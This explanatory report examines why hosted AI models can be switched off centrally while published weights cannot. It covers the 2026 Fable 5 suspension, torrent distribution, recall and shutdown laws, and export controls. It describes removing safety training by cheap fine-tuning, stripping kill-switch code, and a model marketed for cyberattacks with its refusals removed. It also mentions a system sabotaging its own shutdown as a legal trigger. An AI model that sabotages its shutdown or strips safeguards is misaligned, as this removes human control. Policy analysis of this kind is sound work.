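# Why widely copied AI models cannot be recalled or switched off centrally

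## Switching off a hosted model and switching off a downloadable one

Who can switch off an AI model depends mostly on who holds its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the weights are only on servers controlled by the developer and its cloud partners, the developer can stop the model for everybody within hours, as the US company Anthropic did with two of its Claude models on June 12, 2026. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can keep running the model, and nobody can switch off all the copies centrally. A coordinated order to stop running AI across one or more societies, called a halt, would have to deal with both kinds of model.

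### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the company received an export-control directive from the US government, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order came from the Commerce Department. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

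The government's order allowed American customers to keep their access. But it took effect immediately, and in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) Anthropic explains that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut off everyone, though the government had not ordered a shutdown. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The public notices show roughly how quickly access was cut off. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status page, dates the company's notice to 12:50 am on June 13. That is apparently Universal Time, which makes it 8:50 pm Eastern on June 12, three and a half hours after the directive arrived. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, posted its notice at 9:26 pm Eastern, according to the timeline in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The cut-off itself may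 have come somewhat before these announcements.

Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the set comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the next day, 19 days after the suspension, Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services. Customers of the cloud partners waited a little longer.

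### Why one letter was enough

Running a trained model to get answers or actions from it is called inference. When someone asks Claude to plan a trip, the request travels over the internet to a data center, where a copy of the model generates the itinerary, and only the text travels back. The customer has an account and perhaps an access key but never receives the weights, which makes Claude a hosted model.

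The government therefore had to order only one company, Anthropic, which is American and controlled the weights. Anthropic complied while stating publicly that it disagreed. It did so partly because it had received a legal order rather than a request. Bove cites Politico's reporting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily.

The order had to pass from Anthropic to only a few other companies. In November 2026, Anthropic's status page (2026) listed the company's own apps and programming interface and three outside clouds: AWS, Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud. AWS (2026) had announced two routes to Fable 5 at the launch: Amazon's own model service, Bedrock, and a platform that Anthropic operates on AWS. In its June 12 notice, AWS wrote that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, so a request from one company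 to another was sufficient.

Products that build on the model are downstream of the cloud providers. GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, offered Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant, which runs in Visual Studio Code, Xcode, Eclipse and phone apps, among other places. It suspended the model in all of them the same day, without needing access to any programmer's computer.

The cut-off was complete because every request was checked. A server that handles each request separately can refuse any of them, so a suspension takes effect the next time someone sends one. The web-hosting company Netlify, whose gateway passes its customers' requests on to AI developers, posted a notice (preserved in Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026)) that requests to Fable 5 were failing because Anthropic had suspended access. Work already under way also stopped, since an AI agent on a long task sends a new request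 for every step. A writer at ServeTheHome, a site about server hardware, had a software project "stopped in its tracks" because the older Claude models handled it much less accurately.

The same check allowed Anthropic to switch off two models and leave the others on, and later to readmit selected organizations before the general public. Because the check could distinguish users by account but not by citizenship, the ban on foreigners ended up applying to everyone.

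The company switched off Fable 5 by refusing requests. The model's weights were still on the servers, so the company could easily restore it.

### What a developer gives away when it publishes a model

A model is a network of simple processing units, and each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion weights. Training finds good values for the weights by adjusting them over an enormous number of examples. The first and largest stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The trained weights are saved as a set of files.

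Most of those chips are GPUs, processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia sells large ones such as the H100 to data centers and smaller ones to gamers. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count computing capacity in H100-equivalents. A thousand chips with half the computing power of an H100 count as 500 H100-equivalents.

Developers can keep a model for internal use, sell access to it over the internet, or release the weights, perhaps with the training data and code. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats these as points on one spectrum. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, then run the model on their own machines and change it.

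One way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further to alter its behavior. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so anyone who starts from published weights gets nearly all of that investment for free.

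Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and usually a little worse. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, a model with 120 billion weights takes up 240 gigabytes. At four bits per weight, it takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on far cheaper hardware.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so it works even when that model is hosted. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the written reasoning of its large R1 model to fine-tune smaller ones, in one case reportedly for about $10,000. Some of a hosted model's abilities may therefore survive in other models after its developer switches it off.

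### The same order, sent to the developer of a downloaded model

OpenAI has released both kinds of model. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. A few months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which has since reached more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and concludes that OpenAI could not have reversed the second release. OpenAI knew this beforehand. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that attackers could retrain the models for harmful purposes, and that the company would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

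If a government sent OpenAI a letter about gpt-oss-120b like the one it sent Anthropic, OpenAI could stop offering the files. Hugging Face and other sites that distribute the weights, which partly correspond to the short list of partners, could take their pages down. Companies that run the model on their own servers could each refuse requests from their own paying customers.

Anthropic could tell its partners to act because it knew them and they depended on it, whereas OpenAI has no list of the people who hold gpt-oss-120b. Even their number is uncertain. Three million downloads a month does not mean three million new owners, since one automated system may fetch the same files many times and a single downloader can pass copies to any number of people. Casper and colleagues note that researchers find it hard to establish where open-weight models have spread and what people do with them.

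A downloaded model has no equivalent of the check that a hosted model's provider can run on every request. The model runs on the user's own computer, so no outside server can block a request. Developers often ship open-weight models with filters that block harmful requests, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them.

Theft can put a hosted model in the same position. If its weights leak, the developer can still close its own service, but according to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), it will "in effect be unable to shut down" the systems that others build from the stolen files. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 easily because nobody outside its control had a copy.

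### Four different things a halt could stop

People who talk about shutting AI down may have one of four aims. Each requires different people to act and leaves something different running.

| Aim | Who has to act | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new training | Owners of large numbers of GPUs | Every finished model, hosted or downloaded |
| Stop a hosted service | The developer and its cloud partners | Other developers' services and all downloaded models |
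| Stop new downloads | The developer and the sites that distribute the files | Every copy that someone has already downloaded |
| Stop copies in private hands | Every person or company with a copy | Nothing, provided that all of them comply |

Success at one is little evidence of success at the others. For instance, Anthropic kept training during the June suspension. It built a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that had alarmed the government. A ban on new training would have left Fable 5 online for all its users.

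Proposals to restrain AI development mostly concern the first aim. It looks the most practical of the four as long as large training runs need enormous clusters of chips, which are few and hard to hide. *The Closing Window (2026)*, on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that this may change, because advances in distributed training would let large runs continue on small sites that nobody tracks. Fine-tuning is already beyond any such limit, because data center inspectors would not notice a $200 job.

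The word "recall" causes much of the confusion because it is used in two senses. When Anthropic objected in its June statement to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", it meant closing a hosted service, which it did in an evening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word for copies in private hands when it says that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released". Both statements are accurate, but a recall in the second, stricter sense would mean taking every copy out of use, including those on disconnected hard drives.

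Observers most easily mistake stopping new downloads for a recall, because the model seems to vanish. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a model becomes much less accessible once its distributors stop offering it. A casual user who finds a dead link may well give up, but someone who already has the files will notice no difference.

The number of models switched off is a poor measure of how much AI each of the four would stop, as the June case illustrates. The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If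 it is right, two models were unavailable worldwide for more than two weeks while other models still had the specific ability that prompted the order.

The ban still hurt customers. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift it, complaining that it had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A wider halt would raise the same question about every model at once, namely how much of the world's computing capacity it would idle and what people could still do with the models that kept running.

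## Why published weights cannot be withdrawn

A developer loses track of a published model because people copy the files by many routes, most of them out of its sight.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a recent example. The company released the weights in July 2026, and they take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The file list for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 96 parts of up to about 17 gigabytes each, and the accompanying description also links to ModelScope, a similar Chinese site.

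### From the hosting site to private drives

The hosting site's page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the strongest open-weight model in late 2026, has a button that copies the files into other storage. A company that runs a model on fifty servers will usually download it once and distribute it from an internal mirror, which outsiders never see. Other people keep models on disconnected drives in case the originals disappear from the web.

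Peer-to-peer sharing removes the need for a hosting site. BitTorrent, the best-known system, cuts files into small pieces, and each downloader's computer passes on the pieces it has while it fetches the rest. To join, a downloader needs only a magnet link, a line of text short enough for a social media post. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B this way in December 2023. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of a US Commerce Department report on open-weight models, describes BitTorrent as designed specifically to evade control by any one party.

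Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises torrents of Hugging Face's models that "can never be taken down", but the site's listing appears to show only one computer sharing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765-gigabyte model, and seven sharing the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. For now, the torrents also use Hugging Face itself as a source. If Hugging Face removed the DeepSeek model and that one computer went offline, new users would have nobody to download it from.

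The site is more convincing about authenticity. It lists a fingerprint for every file, a short code that software computes from the file's contents. If a stranger's copy produces the same code, it is identical to the original, so people don't have to trust the stranger.

### How long a copy takes

*The Closing Window* puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. One terabyte was about right for Kimi K2, whose files totaled 958.52 gigabytes (Willison, 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). Kimi K3 is more than 50% larger.

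| Files | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |
| Kimi K2 | 0.96 TB | 2.1 hours | 21 hours |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56 GB | 7.5 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Qwen3.8-27B, one quantized version | 12 GB | 1.6 minutes | 16 minutes |

These times assume that the connection always runs at full speed, which it seldom does. Copying to a portable drive can be much faster. At a gigabyte per second, copying all of Kimi K3 takes 26 minutes, and the model fits on a two-terabyte drive.

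A copy of a copy is as good as the original, so anyone who has the weights can supply them to others. If each holder of Kimi K3 passed on one copy every 3.5 hours, a single copy would become 1,024 in a day and a half. Nobody spreads models that systematically, but transfer speed is not much of an obstacle. The number of people who want a file that large probably limits the spread more.

### Why the developer cannot reach the copies

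A weights file holds numbers and labels that show where in the network each block of numbers belongs. It contains no program. To use it, someone runs separate software that loads the numbers into memory and does the arithmetic. That software usually comes from someone other than the model's developer, and it can work without an internet connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives two examples, Ollama and LM Studio, which run quantized models on consumer hardware.

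A phone app can contact its maker's server each time it starts and shut down if the maker has withdrawn it. Some developers ship a little code with a model's weights, and the loading instructions for Kimi K3.1 Pro include allowing such code to run. A developer could put a similar online check in that code, but the code is readable, so anyone who found the check could delete it.

Training an expiry date into the weights would hardly work better. A model might learn to refuse every request once its input mentions a date after some deadline, but the user decides what date the model sees, if any, and could try to remove the behavior by fine-tuning. Neither method would affect models that have already been released.

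The license travels with the files, but it restrains only people who respect it or whom a court can reach. Kimi K2's license, for instance, required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to display the model's name in their product. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although their license explicitly prohibited it.

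### New versions under new names

Many users never use the original files because they download a version that someone else has changed and uploaded under another name. Unsloth, for example, specializes in quantized builds and versions ready for fine-tuning, and Hugging Face lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code under Unsloth's name. Other people merge two or more related models by combining their weights, often by averaging them, which requires no new training data.

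All these changes alter the files' fingerprints, so a search for exact copies of the original would miss the modified versions. A new name may also hide the connection from people. NTIA's *Public Safety*, another chapter of the Commerce Department report, adds that modifications are difficult to monitor unless the person who made them uploads the result publicly.

Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from August 2026 that counts 151,448 public models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Between 180 and 210 new ones appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba itself claims a total about twice as high.

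| Developer | Downloads | Derived models on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | More than 3 billion in six months, by Alibaba's count | 151,448 |
| Google | 418 million in 2026, by Hugging Face's count | 82,506 |
| Meta | 227 million in 2026, by Hugging Face's count | About 58,000 |

The Meta figure in the last column is calculated from the report's statement that Qwen has 2.6 times as many derivatives. The 2026 download figures run to mid-August, and Alibaba may count downloads differently from Hugging Face.

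As with gpt-oss-120b, the download figures do not show how many copies exist. Hugging Face counts any web request to a model's stored files as a download, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Some of the derivatives are adapters, small files of changes that are useless without the original weights, and many derivatives attract almost no interest. About half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 total downloads, according to Hugging Face (2026).

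The most widely copied models tend to be small. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that people downloaded Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion weights more than 750 million times in 2025. According to Interconnects, adoption of models from newer frontier developers such as Moonshot is negligible. There are therefore probably far fewer copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3 than of a model that fits on a laptop. Recalling the largest models would be somewhat less hopeless as a result, but a single overlooked copy would be enough to restart the spread.

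### LLaMA and WizardLM-2

Two older cases show what happened when developers tried to limit or withdraw weights. In the first, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, on February 24, 2023, and offered the files only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the files on the message board 4chan. NTIA cites The Verge's March 8 report on the leak.

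Meta had some download links and tools for LLaMA taken down, but the files kept circulating. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Hugging Face still lists llama.cpp among the main applications for running models locally. In July 2023 Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its license.

*The Closing Window* suggests that authorities might be able to stop further spread if a developer has shared weights only with a limited group. Meta knew whom it had approved to receive LLaMA, yet the restriction lasted only about a week. A smaller group with more to lose might keep the weights contained for longer, but one careless or defiant member could still leak them.

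A Microsoft research team published the weights of two models under the name WizardLM-2 on April 15, 2024, and took them down about a day later. The team explained that it had missed a required test for toxic output. By then other users had downloaded the files, and they uploaded them again under their own accounts. The models' Apache 2.0 license allows redistribution.

The larger of the two models had about 141 billion weights, which take up about 280 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Downloading that much data takes 38 minutes at one gigabit per second, so even a quick withdrawal came far too late to prevent copying. The case is weaker evidence of how well the copies would have survived a determined effort to remove them, since Microsoft does not seem to have pursued them.

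### Why nobody can verify deletion

If a government ordered every holder of a model to delete it, and everybody obeyed, the government would still have no way to confirm that the copies were gone. *The Closing Window* calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem", even for models that their developer has never released.

Part of the difficulty comes from training. A large training run keeps many instances of the weights on different chips at once and saves checkpoints, snapshots of the unfinished model, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. By the time the model is finished, many machines hold copies of it or of its late stages. Some developers, such as the US research institute Ai2, also publish their checkpoints. Ai2 (2026) has nearly two petabytes of storage on Hugging Face for its models and datasets, more than a thousand times the size of Kimi K3.

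A tamper-proof log of every copy made during training would help, but it might not be enough. *The Closing Window* warns of side-channel attacks, in which someone reconstructs secret data from physical traces of a chip's activity, such as its power use. This would be hard for an outside thief but much easier for the developer, who may be the party the inspectors distrust.

Inspection also cannot prove that every copy is gone. A search that finds nothing provides evidence only about the drives it covered, and a drive that fits in a pocket is easy to hide. Even a complete search of a drive can miss a model, because changing one bit of a file gives it a different fingerprint and good encryption makes weights look like random data.

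A state that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove it to its rivals, who might then keep their own copies as insurance. *The Closing Window* recommends that once such a model exists, governments monitor what its developer runs and watch for leaks, but it acknowledges that a leak may have happened before the monitoring began.

### What removal from a hosting site achieves

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3. The uploader had removed the model's refusals and marketed it for cyberattacks. The takedown did little because the same account kept a near-duplicate online. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a month later the account was still offering another GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, though users had to accept conditions first.

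A more thorough removal would still reduce access, because most people download what is easy to find. The 200 most popular models on Hugging Face, about 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads. In a comment that NTIA quotes, GitHub argued that "the default state is obscurity" even for public files, and that platforms largely determine whether material becomes widely available. A torrent shared by only one active computer is technically public, but few people will come across it.

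Taking down an old model can still prevent a lot of copying. Meta released Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2024, and Praas and colleagues count more than 500 million downloads of them in 2025. If the files had disappeared from Hugging Face at the start of that year, some users would have looked for another source. Many would probably have switched to a different model, and much of the automated traffic would have failed.

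Software that fetches a model by name from Hugging Face stops working when the page disappears, unless it has kept a local copy. Someone then has to find the files elsewhere and point the software to them. Pirate Face advertises a replacement service, still marked "soon", that would let users fix the problem by changing one setting. Adapters would also lose some of their use, because new users could no longer easily get the original weights that adapters need.

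How much all this would slow the spread is uncertain and depends heavily on timing. If a site removed a model the size of Kimi K3 within an hour of publication, most downloaders might not yet have a complete set of files. After a month, removal would mainly affect people who had not yet tried the model.

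## What a ban or recall order can reach

A government that wants a published model out of use has to give orders to the developer, the sites that distribute the files, the cloud companies that rent out computers, the businesses that use the model, or private people with a copy at home. Laws and bills on shutting down AI mostly address the developer. Governments have ordered people to remove AI products they already had, but mainly from government computers.

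### The EU's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act (2024) allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines took effect on August 2, 2026. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not from Article 93.

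The Act defines a recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, but not for the models inside them. A recall of a system is any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or its disabling. If the same definition applies to models, a developer might satisfy the Commission by taking down its download page and asking users to delete their copies, even if few complied.

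The Commission can send an Article 93 request only to the provider. Under its July 2025 guidelines, the provider is the developer who uploads a model, not the site that stores it. Someone who modifies the model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Hardly any of the people who made the Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face can have used that much.

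Article 79 gives national authorities a broader power over finished systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They can order any operator, including a distributor or business user, to withdraw or recall such a system within at most 15 working days. An authority could use this power against a hospital's faulty diagnostic tool built on a downloaded model. But it would have to find each system and show that it was dangerous. People who use AI for purely personal purposes also do not count as operators.

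### Shutdown duties in two American bills

Senate Bill 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of any model that cost more than $100 million to train. Defenders of open-weight models objected that no developer could shut down copies on other people's computers. In the final text, the requirement covered only training runs, models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so a company could have published its weights and still complied by keeping a switch for its own servers.

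Another clause would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines used by any customer renting enough capacity to train such a model. This would have reached some downloaded copies on rented hardware, but only those of very large customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, the frontier AI law that California adopted a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

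The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would create a federal duty. A company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut its system down if it met three conditions:

- The system took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices.
- The company offers it to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
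- The company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that the "AI Kill Switch" bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because people take the published files and change whatever they want, but he did not rule out including them in an alert system later.

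The bill does not exclude open-weight models by name, however. A cloud company that earned $500 million a year from hosting one could apparently fall under the bill, and the government could then order that company to stop, but copies elsewhere would keep running. The cost threshold would exclude many open-weight models anyway. DeepSeek estimated the chip rental cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, and newer models cost more.

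The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security issue an emergency order only after a serious incident, such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown or unintentionally causing ten deaths. The order could go only to the company involved, so the bill would not authorize a general halt either. The company would have to preserve the weights, so the order would switch the model off without destroying it. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

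DHS would update the bill's definitions every year, taking into account how developers make their weights available. It could therefore extend the duty to some developers of open-weight models, but those developers still could not switch off other people's copies.

Rep. Ted Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January. If it isn't, it would have to be reintroduced.

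### Export controls end at publication

The order that took Fable 5 offline in June was an export control that required Anthropic to get a license before exporting the model to foreigners, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Export law applies to anyone who exports a controlled model, so if the weights leaked, a cloud company or a private person who sent them abroad could also be breaking the law.

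The Export Administration Regulations, the main US export rules for commercial technology, do not apply to most unclassified software and technology that has been published, meaning that it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough to count as publishing it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that specifically controlled the weights of very large models, but this rule also excluded published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The general exclusion for published material is older and did not depend on it.

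Export controls can cover secret weights, but they would no longer apply if the developer made the weights public. A government that wants to use these controls against an open-weight model therefore has to act before the release, if it can act at all.

Chinese models pose a more basic difficulty, because nobody exports them from the United States. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what Americans may send to the companies on it. The Chinese developer Zhipu is on the list, yet anyone can download its newest model. The US standards agency NIST considers that model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. One candidate is the supply of chips, because chips have to be physically carried across a border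 and weights do not.

The table shows whom each law or bill allows a government to order to act.

| Law or bill | Developer | Hosting site | Cloud provider | Business user | Private person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Only over a dangerous finished system | Only over a dangerous finished system | Only over a dangerous finished system | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not passed) | If it meets the three conditions | No | If it meets the three conditions | If it meets the three conditions | No |
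| SB 1047 (vetoed) | For copies it controls | No | For very large customers | No | No |
| US export controls, unpublished weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US export controls, published weights | No | No | No | No | No |

### Removal orders for government computers

A government has much more power over its own machines. In early 2025, the Virginia governor's *EO 46* directed state employees and contractors to delete DeepSeek's apps from government-issued devices by February 12. The main app connects to a hosted model, so deleting it removes no weights.

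DHS went further on July 24, 2026, ordering federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not apply to their national security systems. Under the same supply-chain law, defense and intelligence agencies need separate orders from the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

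An agency can search its own computers and discipline staff who disobey. It will have more trouble with a supplier's product that contains a modified DeepSeek model under another name, because it may have to rely on the supplier to disclose the model. Private businesses and individuals may go on using DeepSeek, according to *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026).

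### Whom a general ban would stop

The United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models as of October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). People disagree about what a ban would achieve.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes banning open-weight models as a class but would ban those that fail a safety assessment. He argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that users need a site like Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and that American law can reach all of these. He says an outlawed model would survive only underground, where ordinary companies would not want to look for it. He points out that governments ban guns and copyright infringement even though some people ignore the law.

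MacCarthy quotes the opposing view from the AI reporter Tony Peng, who writes that published weights spread around the world in minutes. Peng thinks a ban would stop only "legitimate American companies and researchers", while bad actors abroad would simply download the files. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web software project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, that a government should block a release only if this would meaningfully reduce the danger, rather than shift access to another country or distribution channel.

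Peng exaggerates the speed, at least for the largest models, which take hours to download even over a fast connection, though that is still far quicker than any legislature can act. MacCarthy overstates how much users depend on American companies. Kimi K3 is also on the Chinese site ModelScope, and someone who already has the files and enough hardware doesn't need a hosting site or a cloud service.

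A ban that named only the original model would miss modified versions, which can be more dangerous. According to the House committees' report, Zhipu's newest model originally refused about 95% of harmful requests, but testers reduced its refusal rate to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

MacCarthy and Peng largely have different users in mind. MacCarthy concedes that US law cannot easily reach offshore facilities and customers, and he wants China's help with those. Peng accepts that a ban would stop law-abiding Americans from using a model. MacCarthy considers that a success, while Peng considers it the whole problem. A ban could therefore end most American use of a model but do little to stop the people it was aimed at.

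### Chinese models in American companies

Even law-abiding companies might take a while to comply. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models in American business. They warned that removing the models once they are established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

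In the report's foreword, "years" describes a pattern the chairs saw in earlier Chinese technology, chiefly Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion program to replace. They fear that AI will follow the same pattern. When they discuss AI models themselves, they write that replacing adapted versions "can take months of work" and that tracing them is far harder than locating a piece of equipment.

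The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had used 25 Chinese model families more than trivially, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. Replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but most other uses could switch to another model almost immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This is one company's estimate, and a hospital or a power company might need longer.

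The six months are for fitting a substitute, since deleting the old files takes minutes. In a halt there would be no substitute AI to wait for, so DoorDash could stop the embedded model the same day if it accepted that part of its system would fail. Every company in that position would probably ask regulators for an extension.

Airbnb's use fits MacCarthy's argument well. The company runs customized Qwen models on the infrastructure of US-based providers for customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day. A government could order either Airbnb or those providers to stop, and both are easy to find and have a lot to lose by refusing.

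Other uses are harder to see. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main in-house model of its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid or contracted with a Chinese developer, so no sales records would have revealed their use of Chinese models, and the committees had to ask the companies.

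To make such use visible, the chairs recommend an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product, and a standard for recording where models come from. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. A bill of materials would help inspectors at a company that fills it in honestly, but it would not reveal a copy on a private computer.

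The three companies in the report cooperated with Congress, so they are poor evidence of how determined users would respond to a ban. The foreword describes a more relevant case. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A US ban could have hindered that attacker only if the attack depended on an American hosting site or cloud service.

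## Earlier attempts to suppress copied files and code

Courts and governments tried to suppress copied files long before anyone published AI weights. Their targets included an encryption program, a tool for unlocking DVDs, pirated music and films, plans for 3D-printed guns, and software that hides cryptocurrency payments. All of these are still available, but some of the orders drove most users away, at least for a while.

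### PGP and US export law

The American programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) to encrypt email, and in June 1991 somebody posted it on the internet. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a license was a felony. Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 and dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted*. A conviction could have meant 51 months in prison. PGP quickly spread around the world anyway, as Zimmermann's lawyer Dubois reports in *Dubois' correspondence*.

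The export rules covered electronic code but not books. In 1997 the source code of a new PGP version appeared in the United States as 12 printed volumes totalling 6,000 pages. Activists took the volumes to Norway and scanned them back into electronic form, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*.

Foreigners could also write their own encryption software. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 about a year and a half earlier. They judged the foreign products as good as American ones on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that opposed the controls, partly funded their work.

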